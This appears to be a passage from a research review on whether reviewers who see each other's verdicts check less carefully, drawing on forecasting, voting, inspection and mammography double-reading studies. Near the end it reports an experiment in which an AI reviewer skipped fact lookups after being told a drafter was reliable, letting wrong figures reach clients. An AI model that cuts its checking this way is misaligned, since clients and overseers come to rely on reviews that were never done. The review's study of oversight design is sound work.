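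Da and Huang could tell from the site's logs who had opened that page. They analysed 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. Forecasts from users who had kept the page open for more than five seconds were about 0.7 cents more accurate than other forecasts for the same announcement. But the consensus was about 3.8 cents less accurate when everyone had looked first than when nobody had, a large difference given that the median consensus error was 3 cents. Da and Huang also split the forecasts for each announcement into those made with and without looking, and the average of those made without looking was more accurate 59% of the time.

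These users chose whether to look, and those who did may have had less information of their own, so in 2015 Da and Huang ran a randomised trial with Estimize. For randomly chosen companies and users, the site hid the other users' forecasts and the Estimize consensus. It left Wall Street's consensus visible so that users who knew nothing about a company still had a sensible starting point. Da and Huang matched each blinded forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see everything. The two groups had similar experience and past accuracy.

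Users who could see the other forecasts were about 0.2 cents more accurate individually, and their forecasts were less spread out. But the average of the blinded forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. If the two methods were equally good, blinding would do at least this well by chance about one time in forty, so this is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence.

As soon as blinded users submitted a forecast, they saw the hidden figures and could revise it. In the first round of the trial, which covered 13 companies, revisions moved forecasts a little more than halfway towards the consensus on average. After revision, individual forecasts were more accurate for ten of the companies, but the consensus was less accurate for ten, more accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

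Most of these changes were tiny. The ten losses total about 3.2 cents a share. The two gains total about the same, because revision brought the consensus for one company, Gilead, 2.9 cents closer to the truth. In this round, blinding produced the better consensus more often but did not reduce the total error.

The revisions also help distinguish copying from reduced checking. These users had done any research before they saw the other forecasts, and in the first round half of them revised within ten minutes. Any harm to the consensus therefore came mainly from users giving their own findings less weight. In the comparison between blinded and unblinded users, some of the harm could also have come from less research, because unblinded users could see the consensus before they started work. The logs record which Estimize pages users opened, but not how long they spent studying a company's accounts.

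Among users who arrived at a company's page, the blinded ones were more likely to submit a forecast. Free riding could explain this, since users who saw the consensus may have felt that their own forecast wasn't needed. Curiosity could explain it equally well, because blinded users had to submit a forecast before they could see the hidden figures.

In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from each user until that user had made their own. Da and Huang found that, across 1,641 companies, the Estimize consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the trial and 64% of the time in the year after the switch. The comparison with Wall Street allows for changes that affected all forecasters, but other changes on the site could have contributed. The improvement was largest for companies with ten forecasts or fewer, from 55% to 64%, and smallest for those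 with more than 30, from 62% to 67%. Most panels of overseers are closer in size to the smaller groups of forecasters.

### Votes and ratings given in turn

Seeing earlier votes can also make individual yes-or-no verdicts more accurate but majority verdicts less accurate. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) had groups of about a dozen people choose between two answers to questions on topics such as art, geometry and history. In one condition, participants answered in turn and saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. In the other, they saw no votes. Across eight sessions, on the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, majorities were right 179 times out of 200 without visible votes and 160 times with them. Individual votes were more accurate when people could see the earlier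 ones.

Yang and Grenier (2025), in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, explain this with three groups of three people. In each group, two people would get an easy question right alone, so six of the nine people and all three majorities are right. When they answer in turn, the third member switches to the right answer in two of the groups, where the majority was already right. In the last group, the person who is wrong happens to speak first and persuades one of the others. Now seven of the nine people are right, but only two of the three majorities are.

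Frey and van de Rijt ran a second experiment online that included groups of 100. Later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities persisted on difficult ones.

Visible votes sometimes helped when most people would have been wrong alone. One such question asked whether Helen of Troy was the wife of Agamemnon or Menelaus, and 63% of those who answered alone in the laboratory wrongly chose Agamemnon. On questions like this, visible votes increased how often the majority was right, from 35% to 57.5% in the laboratory and from 9% to 30% in online groups of 100, but made no difference in online groups of 15. The laboratory result rests on only five questions. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early votes for the right answer may lead later people to notice something they would otherwise have missed. If so, a visible verdict can sometimes prompt more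 careful checking.

A single early vote can also affect a much larger crowd. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some comments on a news site an upvote or a downvote, in an experiment covering 101,281 comments over five months. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment positively and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Users tended to correct artificial downvotes. According to *How online ratings affect your judgment* (MIT News), upvotes snowballed on stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not on economics, IT or general news.

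Because the team chose the comments at random, comment quality cannot explain the difference in ratings. The experiment shows that an early vote biased later ones, but not how much accuracy the crowd lost, because a comment has no correct score. It also can't show whether users read the upvoted comments less carefully or read them just as carefully and liked them more. The difference between upvotes and downvotes is worrying for a panel, because members might scrutinize a mistaken objection but accept a mistaken approval. However, reviewers whose job is to find faults may behave differently from people reading the news.

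### When seeing other answers helps

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that exchanging estimates can make a group more accurate. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of calories in a meal, and randomly assigned them to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group whose members saw no other answers. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones.

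The shape of a network can affect the accuracy of a group's average guess. Suppose the right answer is 100, and two people guess 100 and two guess 140, so the average is 120. If everyone sees the average and moves halfway towards it, the average stays at 120. If the two people who guessed correctly are more confident and keep their guesses, only the other two move, and the average improves to 115. But if everyone sees only one person's guess, which is 140, and the other three move halfway towards it, the average rises to 130. A decentralised network can therefore benefit when better-informed people are more stubborn, while a centralised one depends heavily on the person in the middle.

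The effect of social influence also depends on the group's starting estimates. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a theoretical paper that reproduces the Zurich results, concludes that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

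Studies of sequential collaboration, the method volunteers use to edit Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, are more encouraging. One person makes an entry, and each later person either changes it or leaves it alone. Maren Mayer and Daniel Heck tested this in three online studies published in 2022. Participants in chains of four or six answered general-knowledge questions or placed European cities on a map. They saw only the latest version and did not know their place in the chain or how often anyone had changed the entry. Entries became more accurate along the chain. The final ones were about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent answers, and sometimes more so.

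In *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration*, Mayer, Broß and Heck (2023) then tested whether this happens because people mostly change what they know about. They first measured 281 people's knowledge of geography by having them place 17 cities on blank maps. The participants then saw 40 other cities already marked on the map, at varying distances from the right place, and could move each mark or leave it. In this and two further experiments, people with more expertise changed entries more often and improved them more. They also had more influence on the final entry when they came later in the chain, whereas early voters have the most influence when people vote in turn.

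### What decides the direction

Visible verdicts do less harm if everyone has first answered alone. Yang and Grenier fitted one model to data from four earlier experiments. In the model, when people answer easy questions in turn, seeing earlier answers makes majorities less accurate. If everyone answers alone first and then revises, a moderate amount of influence makes majorities more accurate, because one wrong person at the start cannot sway the whole group. Both effects reverse for questions that most people get wrong alone. In a 2022 experiment by Joshua Becker and colleagues, which used a first round of independent answers, groups that started mostly right improved and groups that started mostly wrong got worse, as the model predicts.

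Yang and Grenier reanalysed data from earlier experiments and found that, in the three where people voted in turn, groups tended to be either mostly right or mostly wrong on moderately difficult questions. A near-unanimous panel could therefore have reached the opposite verdict if its members had voted in a different order.

It also matters whether people can decline to judge and how the panel records it when they do. In sequential collaboration, someone who knows nothing about a city can leave the mark where it is, and nobody counts this as another vote for its position. If a panel records the same decision as an approval, the entry appears to have passed another check. But permission to abstain doesn't remove social influence. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which participants were encouraged to admit when they didn't know an answer and saw only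 a summary of the group's answers, yet still influenced each other substantially.

Giving a reason with a verdict can make the verdict easier to check. In Frey and van de Rijt's laboratory experiment, one question asked whether the solution to 1/x = 1 + x is about 0.62 or 0.82. Someone who sees only a tally in favour of 0.62 can copy it, but if she is also told to put 0.62 into both sides, she can confirm the answer in a few seconds. Mayer and colleagues explain that groups benefit from a member's expertise when the others can recognise a correct solution. A reason is less useful if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem from scratch.

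How a group pays its members can also change how much they conform. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), people conformed more, gave less diverse answers, and did worse as a group when they were paid for their own accuracy than when they were paid for the group's. This fits the theory that bonuses for individual accuracy encourage copying when verdicts are visible. But the result is about conformity, and a shared reward can still reduce effort.

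Whether to show reviewers each other's verdicts depends partly on how the verdicts will be used. If a clinic acts only on the last reviewer's opinion, it may do better to show her the earlier ones, since that usually makes an individual more accurate. If it counts votes, it should count those that reviewers gave before seeing anyone else's. Estimize's method of hiding forecasts first and showing them afterwards can provide both independent and informed forecasts, as long as the site keeps the original forecasts as well as the revised ones. A manager who tracks only each reviewer's accuracy could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because showing verdicts can make every reviewer more accurate while making the panel's decisions worse.

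## Experiments that measured checking effort directly

A second checker who agrees with the first may have done the whole check or almost none of it. Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) noted that some writers attribute the good results of pairs to the stimulating presence of a colleague, while others attribute their poor results to social loafing. Results alone can't show which explanation is right, so an experimenter has to record what people look at before they decide.

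Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have built tasks that record participants' checking. In some, participants must click to see each reading from a machine. In others, an image stays blurred until they move a small window over it with the mouse.

### Two people watching one machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, operate a simulated chemical plant. Each participant had to order chemicals, change the coolant in two vessels, and watch an automatic system that controlled a series of reaction chambers, all at the same time. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To verify the diagnosis, the participant had to click on two readings. If the participant did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared, leaving them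 free to continue with the other jobs.

One group believed they alone were responsible for all three jobs. The other group believed that a partner at the next workstation was also watching the automatic system, and that only the pair's joint result would count. Partners couldn't see each other's checks. Over 48 minutes and 144 chambers, people working alone fully checked 112 chambers on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Each pair together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

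A pair therefore made about 57 more checks than a single operator but covered only 13 more chambers. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and had chosen their chambers independently, they would have covered about 137 chambers. The difference in how often people checked alone and with partners also grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with partners checked slightly less.

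The automatic system never failed in that experiment, so skipping a check did no harm. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier experiment with 46 people that included surprise failures. People who believed they had a partner were more likely to miss them. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two more such experiments. People who shared the monitoring made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

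In the 2018 experiments, some people who worked with a partner expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They each checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so two of them together did better than one person alone.

None of these people could see a partner's verdicts, so they can't have been copying. They put in less effort when either partner's check would count for both, as the theory of shared outcomes predicts, but not when they expected someone to look at their individual results.

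### One checker after another

Cymek also describes two experiments that she and Dietrich Manzey published in 2022, in which the second person in a pair started from work that the first had finished. Participants again had three jobs at once, including checking the quality of chemicals. They did the checking alone, first in a pair or second in a pair. When the second checkers couldn't see the first checkers' verdicts, neither group checked less than people working alone.

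Second checkers checked far less than people working alone when they could see the first checker's verdicts and those verdicts were almost always right. They also missed more of the defects that the first checker had overlooked. According to a later account by Cymek and two colleagues, the second checkers checked less over time as they learned how reliable the first checker was. First checkers did not reduce their effort, perhaps because they knew someone would see their verdicts.

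The second checkers saved time by checking less, but they put no more effort into the parallel task for which they alone were responsible. Some of the effort they saved therefore did not go into other work.

Blinded checkers kept up their effort here, while people in the monitoring experiments, who also couldn't see each other's verdicts, did not. This difference is harder to explain. Working in turn may make people feel more responsible than working side by side, but the experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

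### Searching images with and without marks

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing jobs. Participants searched grainy images that resembled mammograms for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. A tenth of the 320 images contained an E. The images appeared four at a time, and the frame around them turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36 to encourage participants to move on. Participants sharpened the images with the mouse, and the computer recorded how long they searched and how much of each image they uncovered.

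In the first experiment, each of 60 people worked either alone, as the first member of a pair or as the second member, and partners couldn't see each other's marks. Individuals in all three groups spent a similar time on each image, uncovered between 87% and 90% of it and found similar numbers of targets. When Cymek combined the partners' results, pairs had found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two independent solo searchers would have found about 64%. The pairs found more because two people searched each image, and neither clearly searched harder than someone working alone. Pairs also averaged more false alarms over the whole session, 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

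With about 20 people in each group, this experiment could reliably detect only large differences in effort between groups. It is good evidence against a collapse in effort among blinded checkers, but it could have missed a small drop.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, Cymek scripted the marks that the second inspectors believed came from their partner. In the first 240 images, the marks showed every target and nothing else. The last 80 images had no marks, as if a good inspector had become tired or distracted. The table shows the averages. The number of targets is for the last 80 images only, which contained nine.

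| | Search time per image | Area uncovered | Targets found, out of nine | False alarms in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 s | 89% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First in a pair | 8.9 s | 91% | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second in a pair, marks visible | 7.0 s | 87% | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Both members combined | 16.0 s | 98% | 6.1 | 4.3 |

The second inspectors spent 21% less time searching each image than the first inspectors but only 8% less than people working alone, and the 8% difference could easily be due to chance. Much of the 21% gap came from first inspectors searching longer than people working alone, perhaps because they expected a partner to see their marks. A hospital that compared its first and second readers might find a similar gap and wrongly attribute all of it to loafing by the second.

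The visible marks most clearly reduced false alarms. Second inspectors raised about a quarter as many as people working alone. For three quarters of the session, their partner had marked every target, so they had good reason to think that a suspicious patch without a mark was noise. They found almost as many of the nine unmarked targets as people working alone did.

Second inspectors also agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 versus 6.1 out of 7), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cymek takes this as a sign that people knew they were searching differently and had perhaps adopted a "quick-check mentality".

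On the last 80 images, pairs found 67% of the targets in this experiment and 70% in the blinded one, so showing the marks seems to have made little difference to how many targets a pair found. But Cymek formed the pairs only in the analysis, by combining the results of real first inspectors with those of people who had seen scripted marks. The marks had stopped before the last 80 images, so a second inspector could not remove a colleague's correct mark or be reassured by marks on only some of the targets. The real first inspectors also found less than half of the targets, and someone who saw their work might have searched much harder.

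### How reliable the first checker seems

A second checker's effort depends on what she thinks of the first. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, tested this with a routine error-checking task. According to Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, participants looked for 12 errors that the experimenters had planted in transcripts. Some worked alone, and others believed that a fellow student, a faculty member, a computer, or a combination of these would check the same work before or after them.

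Conte and Jacobs found that people spent less time and missed more errors when someone highly reliable had already done the check, but not when the first checker was less reliable. They also found that making people accountable could increase their accuracy and the time they spent on the task.

Bertović looked for the same effect in materials testing, where inspectors use ultrasound and similar methods to find flaws without damaging a component. She gave participants, most of them trainees, 20 ultrasound images of a copper part from a canister for spent nuclear fuel. The images contained 37 flaws, which participants had to find and measure.

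In Bertović's first experiment, 29 people did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing another inspector would check the same images afterwards. They did equally well both times, but they missed only one flaw on average, so there was little room for a loss of effort to show up in their results. Bertović did not measure effort directly.

In Bertović's second experiment, 55 people checked a report supposedly written by another inspector. It contained 13 errors: three missed flaws, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. She told some participants that this inspector had years of experience and told the others nothing about him. She expected the first group to check less carefully, but the two groups performed alike. Participants could see that the report was poor, and most rated their own work above their supposedly experienced colleague's.

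Participants corrected many of the missed flaws and false alarms, but there were as many wrong measurements after their check as before it. Bertović thinks they were compensating for a weak partner, which people tend to do when a task matters to them. She had no group doing the same check without a partner, so she couldn't test this directly. The experiment does suggest that people give little weight to someone's reputation for experience once they see that person's mistakes. On a panel that shows only approvals, a reviewer might never see the mistakes that would undermine an undeserved reputation.

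### A robot as first inspector

A second inspector sometimes appears to check as thoroughly as ever but still finds fewer defects. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half of them saw red marks that they believed came from a robot arm called Panda, which they had watched photographing boards before the task. The robot did not actually inspect the boards, and the experimenters had scripted the marks. The marks showed every defect in the first 240 images but only 19 out of 24 in the last 80.

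Participants uncovered the boards with a sharpening tool, as in the image-search experiments. They uncovered as much of each board, and took as long, whether they worked after the robot or alone. But those who worked after the robot found on average only 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those who worked alone found 4.2 of them. Both groups thought they had tried hard and done well.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite an earlier study in which people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed a fault, missed the fault, and afterwards didn't know what the information had been. If they are right, a record of time spent or pages opened can show that someone skipped a check, but not that they did it properly.

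Another possible explanation is that people are worse at finding things they rarely find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Participants working alone had been finding defects throughout the session. Those who followed the robot had seen 240 images without a single unmarked defect, so they had less practice at finding defects and less reason to expect one. Visible verdicts can therefore make a second checker less accurate even if she is trying just as hard, because a reliable first checker leaves her little to find.

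Second inspectors in the letter search had the same disadvantage but did not do noticeably worse than people working alone. In that task the marks stopped completely, and the second inspectors may have noticed, since they uncovered slightly more of the images in the last part of the session. The robot kept marking most defects, so its lapses were harder to notice. A second inspector may therefore be more likely to miss faults when a colleague overlooks one occasionally than when the colleague suddenly stops finding any.

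The result is based on five defects per person, in a session of about 90 minutes, with students who knew they were in an experiment. Cymek expects larger losses in real factories. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the research team says that motivation tends to fall much more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. But professional inspectors may know from experience that machines miss things. Only a field study with skilled workers could show which effect is stronger.

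People with an artificial teammate do not always loaf. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, found that some participants left work to an AI system but most used it to extend their own ideas. The experiments in *Idle Minds* (2025) had mixed results, which depended partly on how confident people were in their own knowledge. Neither study was about inspection, where the teammate's work can leave a person with almost nothing to add.

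### Why two checkers often still find more than one

Two people checking the same work can put in much less effort than they would alone and still find more faults than one person. How much less depends on who cuts back and how well one person checks alone.

If only the second checker puts in less effort, the pair catches at least as many faults as the first checker alone, as long as the second doesn't overturn the first's correct findings. In the experiments with visible verdicts, first checkers did not reduce their effort, and pairs still found more faults than people working alone.

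If both partners check less, the benefit of working in a pair can disappear. Suppose a person working alone catches 40% of faults, as in the letter search. If partners miss faults independently, the pair does no better than one person once each partner catches 44% fewer faults than they would alone. If a person working alone catches 90%, a reduction of only 24% has the same effect. This may help explain why pairs did well in the difficult letter search but not in the monitoring experiments, where people working alone already checked most of the chambers.

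Adding checkers can reduce the share of faults a group catches. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each new member makes everyone about 15% less reliable. If one checker catches 70% of faults and each additional colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two checkers together catch 80%, three catch 78% and four catch 68%, which is less than one checker working alone.

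The evidence for double-checking is weaker than its popularity suggests. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, including studies of aviation, chemical manufacturing and proofreading. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Cymek's 2024 results are more favourable to double-checking, but they come from a difficult search task that participants did without other work competing for their attention.

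In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs were more accurate when the two members checked independently than when they checked together. This fits the idea that people rely on each other when they collaborate. But the study measured accuracy rather than effort, so collaborating pairs could also have done worse because confident members talked their partners out of correct answers.

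### When a lighter second check makes sense

It can be sensible to check less after a reliable colleague. Suppose one case in a hundred contains a fault and each check takes a minute. A first checker who catches 90% of faults finds one about every two hours of work. She leaves a fault in only one case in a thousand, so a second checker who catches 70% of the remaining faults finds one about every 24 hours of work. If the first checker catches only 45%, the second finds one about every four hours.

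Whether 24 hours of work is too much to catch one fault depends on how much harm the fault would do and what else the checker could do with the time. It is obviously too much for a typing error in a newsletter, but it may be worthwhile for a fatal dose of a drug. A lighter check also works as a division of labour only if people use the time they save well, and the second checkers in the 2022 experiment did not.

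Someone deciding how much to check also needs to know how reliable the first checker is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer could look up facts before forwarding a draft brief. When the prompt gave the drafter's true error rate of 30%, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the prompt understated the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

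The lighter review saved 21 minutes per draft, but each error that got through took 600 minutes to fix, so the average loss was 135 minutes. Checking less would have saved time overall only if an error took less than about 95 minutes to fix. The reviewer made fewer lookups but became no more willing to accept a draft after a given number of them. In contrast, the people who followed the robot searched for just as long and found less.

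This reviewer was judging a drafter's work rather than another overseer's verdict, but a second checker on a panel faces the same decision. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for when to stop reviewing a kind of work. For example, a reviewer who finds an error rate below 1% acceptable should first see about 300 audits in a row without an error. If the true rate were 1%, a run that long would happen only about one time in twenty. Two or even twenty approvals from colleagues are far too few to meet this standard.

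### Individual feedback and planted targets

In the 2018 monitoring experiments, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore both checking and detection. Shepperd's *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (1993) helps to explain why. He argues that people in groups hold back when they see no value in contributing, don't think their contribution will affect the result, or find that contributing demands too much of them. With individual feedback, each person's result depends on her own work, even if her partner finds the same faults.

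Shepperd's second reason may be common among people who check finished work. Bertović cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of materials inspectors said they were unlikely to find a flaw that another inspector had not already found. An inspector who believes this has little reason to search hard, and if she doesn't, she will find few new flaws, which will seem to confirm her belief.

Feedback can have side effects when people fear the consequences. Bertović also describes a study in which experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally have finished much sooner, because they were afraid their superiors would judge them. They returned to their usual pace after the researchers promised them anonymity. An organisation that announces individual scores may get more careful checking, but it could learn very little about how people work when nobody is measuring them.

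Feedback also requires someone to know the right answers, and in many jobs real faults are so rare that a checker might go months without seeing one. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of baggage so that screeners see targets more often and get used to finding them. Fake weapons also make feedback possible, because the right answers are known. Cymek suggests using fake targets in other kinds of visual inspection too.

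When a second checker can see the first one's verdicts, a target planted before the first check is a poor test of the second checker's own search. The first checker will probably mark it, and the second will only have to confirm the mark. To test the second checker's search, the organiser has to plant the target after the first check or choose one that the first checker missed.

A few planted faults are not enough to judge an individual checker. Someone who catches 70% of faults would catch five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, and could be mistaken for someone who catches only half. The inspection experiments described here used planted faults only to measure performance. They did not compare second checkers who regularly met planted faults with others who didn't, so it is uncertain how well planting faults would keep people searching when a reliable colleague has already checked.

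Cymek proposes something similar for training. New screeners would search after someone fairly good but not perfect, and would see that person's marks. They would learn where to look from the correct marks, and learn from the missed targets that a second search can still find something.

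## Double reading of mammograms and other reviews in practice

Breast screening shows how visible verdicts affect reviewers working on real cases. In many European programmes, two trained readers, often radiologists, examine every woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Researchers can later compare both decisions with the cancers found at screening or in the following years, but they can seldom tell how carefully each reader looked.

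### A million women in England

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared second readings made with and without access to the first reader's opinion for 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. For 34% of the women, the screening software hid that opinion by showing only the word "Entered". If the two readers disagreed, the case went to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group made the final decision.

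When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% of the time if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether the first decision was visible or hidden. These estimates are adjusted for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres.

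Second readers therefore seem to have copied some recalls but not the decisions to pass a woman as clear. The published counts show no sign that they skimmed the images of women the first reader had passed, although these were about 95% of women and a second reader trying to save effort would have skimmed them. Second readers alone caught about 0.79 cancers per 1,000 women when they could see the first reader's decisions and 0.76 when they could not, calculated by subtracting the cancers that first readers caught from the total.

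The reason second readers followed recalls is less clear. A reader who saw a recall might have agreed after a glance, or she might have looked harder than usual because the first reader had apparently found something. Unlike Cymek, who timed each search in the laboratory, Cooper and colleagues had no record of how anyone read the images, so their study shows that second readers conformed but not whether they did so because they checked less.

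Whatever its cause, the extra agreement meant that fewer cases went to arbitration. Second readers who could see the first readers' decisions disputed 33% of their 39,407 recalls, compared with 39% when second readers were blinded. If visibility caused the whole difference, it kept about 2,200 cases from going to an arbitrator. Arbitration would probably have spared most of these women further tests, because arbitrators in the blinded group recalled only about one disputed woman in four (assuming that every recall both readers agreed on went ahead).

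The final results fit this account. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 22.1% when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when she was not. With blinding, there were about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women screened. The number of cancers found did not clearly change.

However, first readers' recall rates also differed between the two groups, even though a first reader has no earlier decision to see. They recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% otherwise. Most centres used only one of the two arrangements, so those that blinded their second readers may have had more experienced staff or served different women. Second readers recalled 4.73% of women when blinded and 5.18% otherwise, a gap of 0.45 percentage points. If the first readers' gap of 0.26 points reflects differences between centres, more than half of the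 second readers' gap may also be due to those differences rather than to blinding.

Cooper and colleagues suggest two other explanations. First readers may decide differently when they expect a colleague to see the result, and regular independent reading may train readers to be more accurate. The team also looked separately at the six centres that used both arrangements, with 179,573 women, and again found fewer recalls under blinding. This removes many of the differences between centres, but readers could turn blinding on or off, so the two groups of cases may still have differed.

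Confounding is a weaker objection to the finding about copied recalls. If the centres where second readers could see the first reader's decision simply had readers who recalled women more readily, their second readers should also have recalled more of the women whom the first reader had passed, but they didn't.

### When one recall is enough

*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014) covers 87,487 mammograms taken between 2009 and 2011 in one Dutch regional programme. The programme switched between blinded and visible reading every month, which avoided most of the differences between centres. There was no arbitration, and a woman had further tests if either reader recommended them.

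The table compares the two countries. Programme sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, counting cancers diagnosed during follow-up as missed. Follow-up lasted three years in England and two in the Netherlands, so sensitivities can be compared only within each country.

| | England, blinded | England, visible | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
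| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% | 22% | 23% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Programme sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83% | 76% |

Blinding reduced recalls in England and increased them in the Netherlands. It raised sensitivity by seven percentage points in the Netherlands but did not raise it in England. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, found that blinding in the Netherlands also led to more needle biopsies of women who turned out not to have cancer. Ultrasound-guided biopsies of these women rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens, and X-ray-guided biopsies rose from 4.7 to 5.9.

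Arbitration explains why blinding changed recalls in opposite directions in the Netherlands and England. Suppose the first reader recalls a healthy woman whom the second reader would have cleared without seeing that verdict. Under the Dutch rule, one recall is enough, so it makes no difference whether the second reader copies it. In England, copying the recall prevents an arbitration that would probably have spared the woman further tests.

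Suppose the first reader misses a cancer that the second would have caught alone, and the second reader copies that decision. The patient is then not recalled. If the second reader had called for a recall, it would certainly have gone ahead in the Dutch programme, but in the English programme the arbitrator might have overruled the second reader.

The Dutch team later tested this by having a third radiologist review the disputed cases, which made up 57% of recalls under blinded reading and 29% under visible reading. Arbitration would have cut recalls from 3.4% to 2.2% under blinded reading and from 2.8% to 2.3% under visible reading. With arbitration, blinded reading would have led to slightly fewer recalls than visible reading, as in England, and a higher share of the women recalled would have had cancer (31% compared with 27.5%).

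Arbitration would also have missed some cancers, lowering sensitivity from 83% to 76% under blinded reading and from 76% to 73% under visible reading. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the team did not directly test the difference between the two methods after arbitration (76% against 73%), and the third radiologist was working after the fact rather than in a clinic. But the exercise shows that blinding mostly produces disagreements, and that its value depends on what a programme does with them. Recalling every woman whose mammogram the readers disagree on finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, while arbitration mainly avoids false alarms.

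The two studies still conflict on whether second readers catch fewer of the first readers' misses when they can see the first readers' decisions. In the Netherlands, copying a recall could not affect who was recalled, so the lower sensitivity must come from women whom the first reader did not recall, unless first readers did worse when their decisions were visible. In England, second readers caught as many of the first readers' misses when they could see the decisions as when they couldn't.

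Chance may explain some of this. The Dutch rates imply only about 67 cancers diagnosed between screens after blinded readings and 90 after visible ones, and the difference in cancers found at screening was not statistically significant. The English study was more than ten times as large but mostly compared different centres. Dutch readers may also have hesitated to overrule a colleague's visible decision because doing so would send a woman straight to hospital, while English readers knew that an arbitrator would make the final decision. Nobody has tested this explanation. Seeing the first reader's decision probably leads second readers to copy some recalls, but the evidence that it also makes them miss cancers comes largely from one Dutch programme.

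### What the second reader adds, and whom she follows

A blinded second reader finds a useful number of cancers that the first reader missed. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. They made about 7.5 recalls for each cancer found, compared with 4.8 for the first readers. Many of the extra cancers were small and slow-growing, and some might never have harmed the women.

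This comparison uses the first readers' results to estimate what a single reader would find. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader as a safety net. If first readers are less careful because a colleague will look later, part of the 13% consists of cancers they would have caught working alone. The study cannot separate these from the cancers a lone reader would have missed.

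*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), an older Dutch study, reported a smaller gain from second readers. Across 106,093 film mammograms, they added 37 cancers to the 492 that first readers had found, or 7.5%. They could see the first opinion but tried not to look until they had formed their own, and the two readers then discussed any disagreement. Blinding may not explain the rise from 7.5% to 13% in the later study, because by then the programme had also replaced film with digital images and recalled far more women. Individual skill also mattered, since two of the eight radiologists found 25 of the 37 extra cancers.

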